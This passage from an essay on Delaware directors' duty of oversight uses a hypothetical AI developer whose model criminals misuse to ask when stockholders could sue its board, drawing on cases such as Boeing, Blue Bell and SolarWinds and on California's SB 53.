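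The other case came after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court let stockholders pursue both kinds of oversight claim. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes the case as combining poor reporting to the board before the aircraft entered service with conscious disregard of safety problems afterwards. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Insurance can therefore spare directors most of the cost even when a claim leads to a settlement.

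Officers owe the duty too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court held that they must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area and report serious warnings to the board. At Larkfield, this would cover the head of research and the risk officer. If either hid a serious warning from the committee, the stockholders might have a better claim against that person than against the directors.

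### A board that never discussed misuse

Suppose Larkfield had never set up a risk committee. For three years its directors discuss funding, products and lawsuits, but never ask whether criminals could use one of its models to cause a catastrophe. The managers run safety tests and publish the framework that California requires. Then a gang uses one of the models to shut down hospitals in several countries.

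A stockholder who wants to sue would start by asking for the board's minutes, which Delaware law often lets stockholders inspect. Three years of minutes that never mention misuse would be useful evidence, because the plaintiff needs specific facts for the case to proceed. The plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that at least half of the board couldn't fairly decide whether Larkfield should sue, since that decision normally belongs to the directors.

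The plaintiff would then compare Larkfield with Blue Bell. Neither board had a committee, regular reports or a schedule for discussing the danger. Larkfield's directors couldn't rely on the managers' compliance with SB 53, just as Blue Bell's directors couldn't rely on food inspections. Larkfield's directors would also struggle to claim that nobody had thought of the danger, because the company's published framework describes it.

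The directors' best defence would be that hacking by criminals is an ordinary business risk. That defence worked for the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used in 2020 to get into its customers' networks. Stockholders sued over the board's oversight of cybersecurity, but a Delaware court dismissed the case because the complaint lacked specific facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School points out that Delaware's courts haven't held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law.

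Larkfield's case falls between Blue Bell and SolarWinds. As with SolarWinds, criminals outside the company did the damage, but they did it with Larkfield's product. Preventing such misuse is part of making the product safe, just as keeping bacteria out of ice cream was for Blue Bell. California also requires Larkfield to manage catastrophic risk, which makes it easier to describe the failure as a failure to comply with the law. A court that accepted this argument would probably let the claim go ahead. This is a guess, because Stanford Law School found that no court had yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as critical in this sense, and that nobody had brought a case.

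If the directors had instead formed a committee, received two reports a year and asked a few questions, the first kind of claim would almost certainly fail, even if their questions were poor. The plaintiff would then have to show that the directors saw a warning and deliberately ignored it. A committee that exists only on paper gives directors less protection. Kandi, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had an audit committee, but in a 2020 case the court looked past what Stanford Law School calls the "trappings of oversight" to the committee's long record of not following up on problems.

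### Whose losses count

Even a successful claim wouldn't compensate the hospitals. Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and the directors, or their insurers, pay the company. Suppose the hospitals and their patients lose $2 billion, and Larkfield settles with some of them for $150 million and pays California $1 million. The stockholders could ask the directors to repay that $151 million, plus the value of any business Larkfield lost. The remaining $1.85 billion in losses to the hospitals and patients wouldn't be part of the case.

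The state laws measure harm differently. Their definition of a catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, and they exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares. A Delaware oversight claim is based on the company's loss, so stockholders have almost nothing to sue over if a failure hurts only outsiders. Those outsiders can sue Larkfield itself, but they can't enforce its directors' duty to the company.

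The same gap exists if Larkfield's board ignores the risk for ten years and no disaster happens, because the company has no loss to recover. The duty can still influence careful directors, who can't know in advance whether a disaster will happen, but a board that expects outsiders to bear most of the damage has less to fear.

Other stockholders have a harder time removing directors when a founder controls the company, but they can still sue. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, yet an $8 billion oversight claim against its directors and officers went to trial in July 2025. It was perhaps the first such trial to involve a director of a public company, according to Yehonatan Shiman in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* collection. The parties settled the day after the trial began, so the court didn't rule on what the directors should have done.

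A founder can choose directors who are unlikely to sue a colleague on the company's behalf. That leaves outside stockholders to sue, and a private company may have few of them apart from employees and investors who wanted the launch. Anthropic's founders control the general vote, but since the company went public it also has stockholders with no obligations to the founders, so its directors are more exposed to such suits than they were before.

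Public-benefit status gives the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI a good defence if they hold back a profitable model, but it doesn't give people harmed by a model a right to sue. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors don't owe a duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the company's public purpose. Only stockholders holding at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance the different interests. Directors still have the ordinary duty of oversight, which focuses on the company's losses.

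OpenAI is a partial exception, because the attorneys general who supervise its nonprofit can object to weak safety oversight without showing that it cost the company money. Larkfield has no nonprofit above it, so it would have no such supervisor.

### Can a signed code be used as evidence?

A stockholder suing Larkfield's directors might point out that the company signed the Code and argue that any careful board would have followed it. Scholars disagree about how much documents like the Code should count.

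Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics argues in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* that directors can have a duty to oversee a risk that no binding law covers if the company relies heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread, and non-binding rules indicate that boards should act. A frontier developer that had signed the Code would meet all three conditions. But the directors won the SolarWinds case, which the centre cites in support, so it is weak authority for holding anyone liable.

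Stanford Law School expects courts to treat a voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of recognised practice when they judge whether a board's oversight system was reasonable. On this view, directors could still choose a different system, and lacking one particular control wouldn't prove a breach. If courts treated the Code the same way, a board with no risk committee could defend itself by showing that the full board did the work.

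Pierluigi Matera is more cautious in the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Delaware courts have never held directors liable merely for failing to detect a risk, and Matera warns that doing so would turn the duty of oversight into a rule against negligence. If an AI system monitoring Larkfield's models missed a serious problem, the directors couldn't have consciously ignored a warning they never received. But Matera accepts that a court should look at the monitoring system itself, so directors who had never asked how it worked might still be liable.

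Matera's argument shows the limits of the Code as evidence. A list of good practices mostly helps to show that a board fell short of them, which is closer to carelessness than to bad faith. The company's signature is more useful as evidence of what the directors knew. Directors who approved it can't easily claim that they had never heard of systemic risk, but it proves much less about them if the chief executive signed without telling them, which the Code allows. The Code can also help the defence, because a board that set up the committee it describes has good evidence that it tried to oversee the risk.

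Signing the Code could therefore increase the risk for directors who then do nothing and reduce it for those who follow through. Refusing to sign, as Meta did, wouldn't be a safe alternative, because the company has the same duties under Article 55 and its directors can still read the Code.

The company's own safety framework may be better evidence than the Code, because its promises are legally binding in California. Robert Rhee, in the same collection as Shiman, lists a knowing violation of the law as a separate form of bad faith. If Larkfield's directors knew the company was releasing a model without the tests its framework required, a stockholder wouldn't have to show that their reporting system was inadequate. The directors would have let the company break the law, and expected profit wouldn't excuse them.

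This depends on the directors knowing what the framework requires. Stanford Law School distinguishes a board whose lawyers never told it about SB 53 from one that heard about the law and ignored it. Both boards have governed badly, but only the second is exposed to a claim of bad faith. That seems to reward ignorance, although directors who deliberately stay ignorant risk the other kind of claim, the one Blue Bell's directors faced. Larkfield's general counsel could remove doubt about what the directors knew by giving each of them the framework, explaining which promises are legally binding, and recording the discussion in the minutes.
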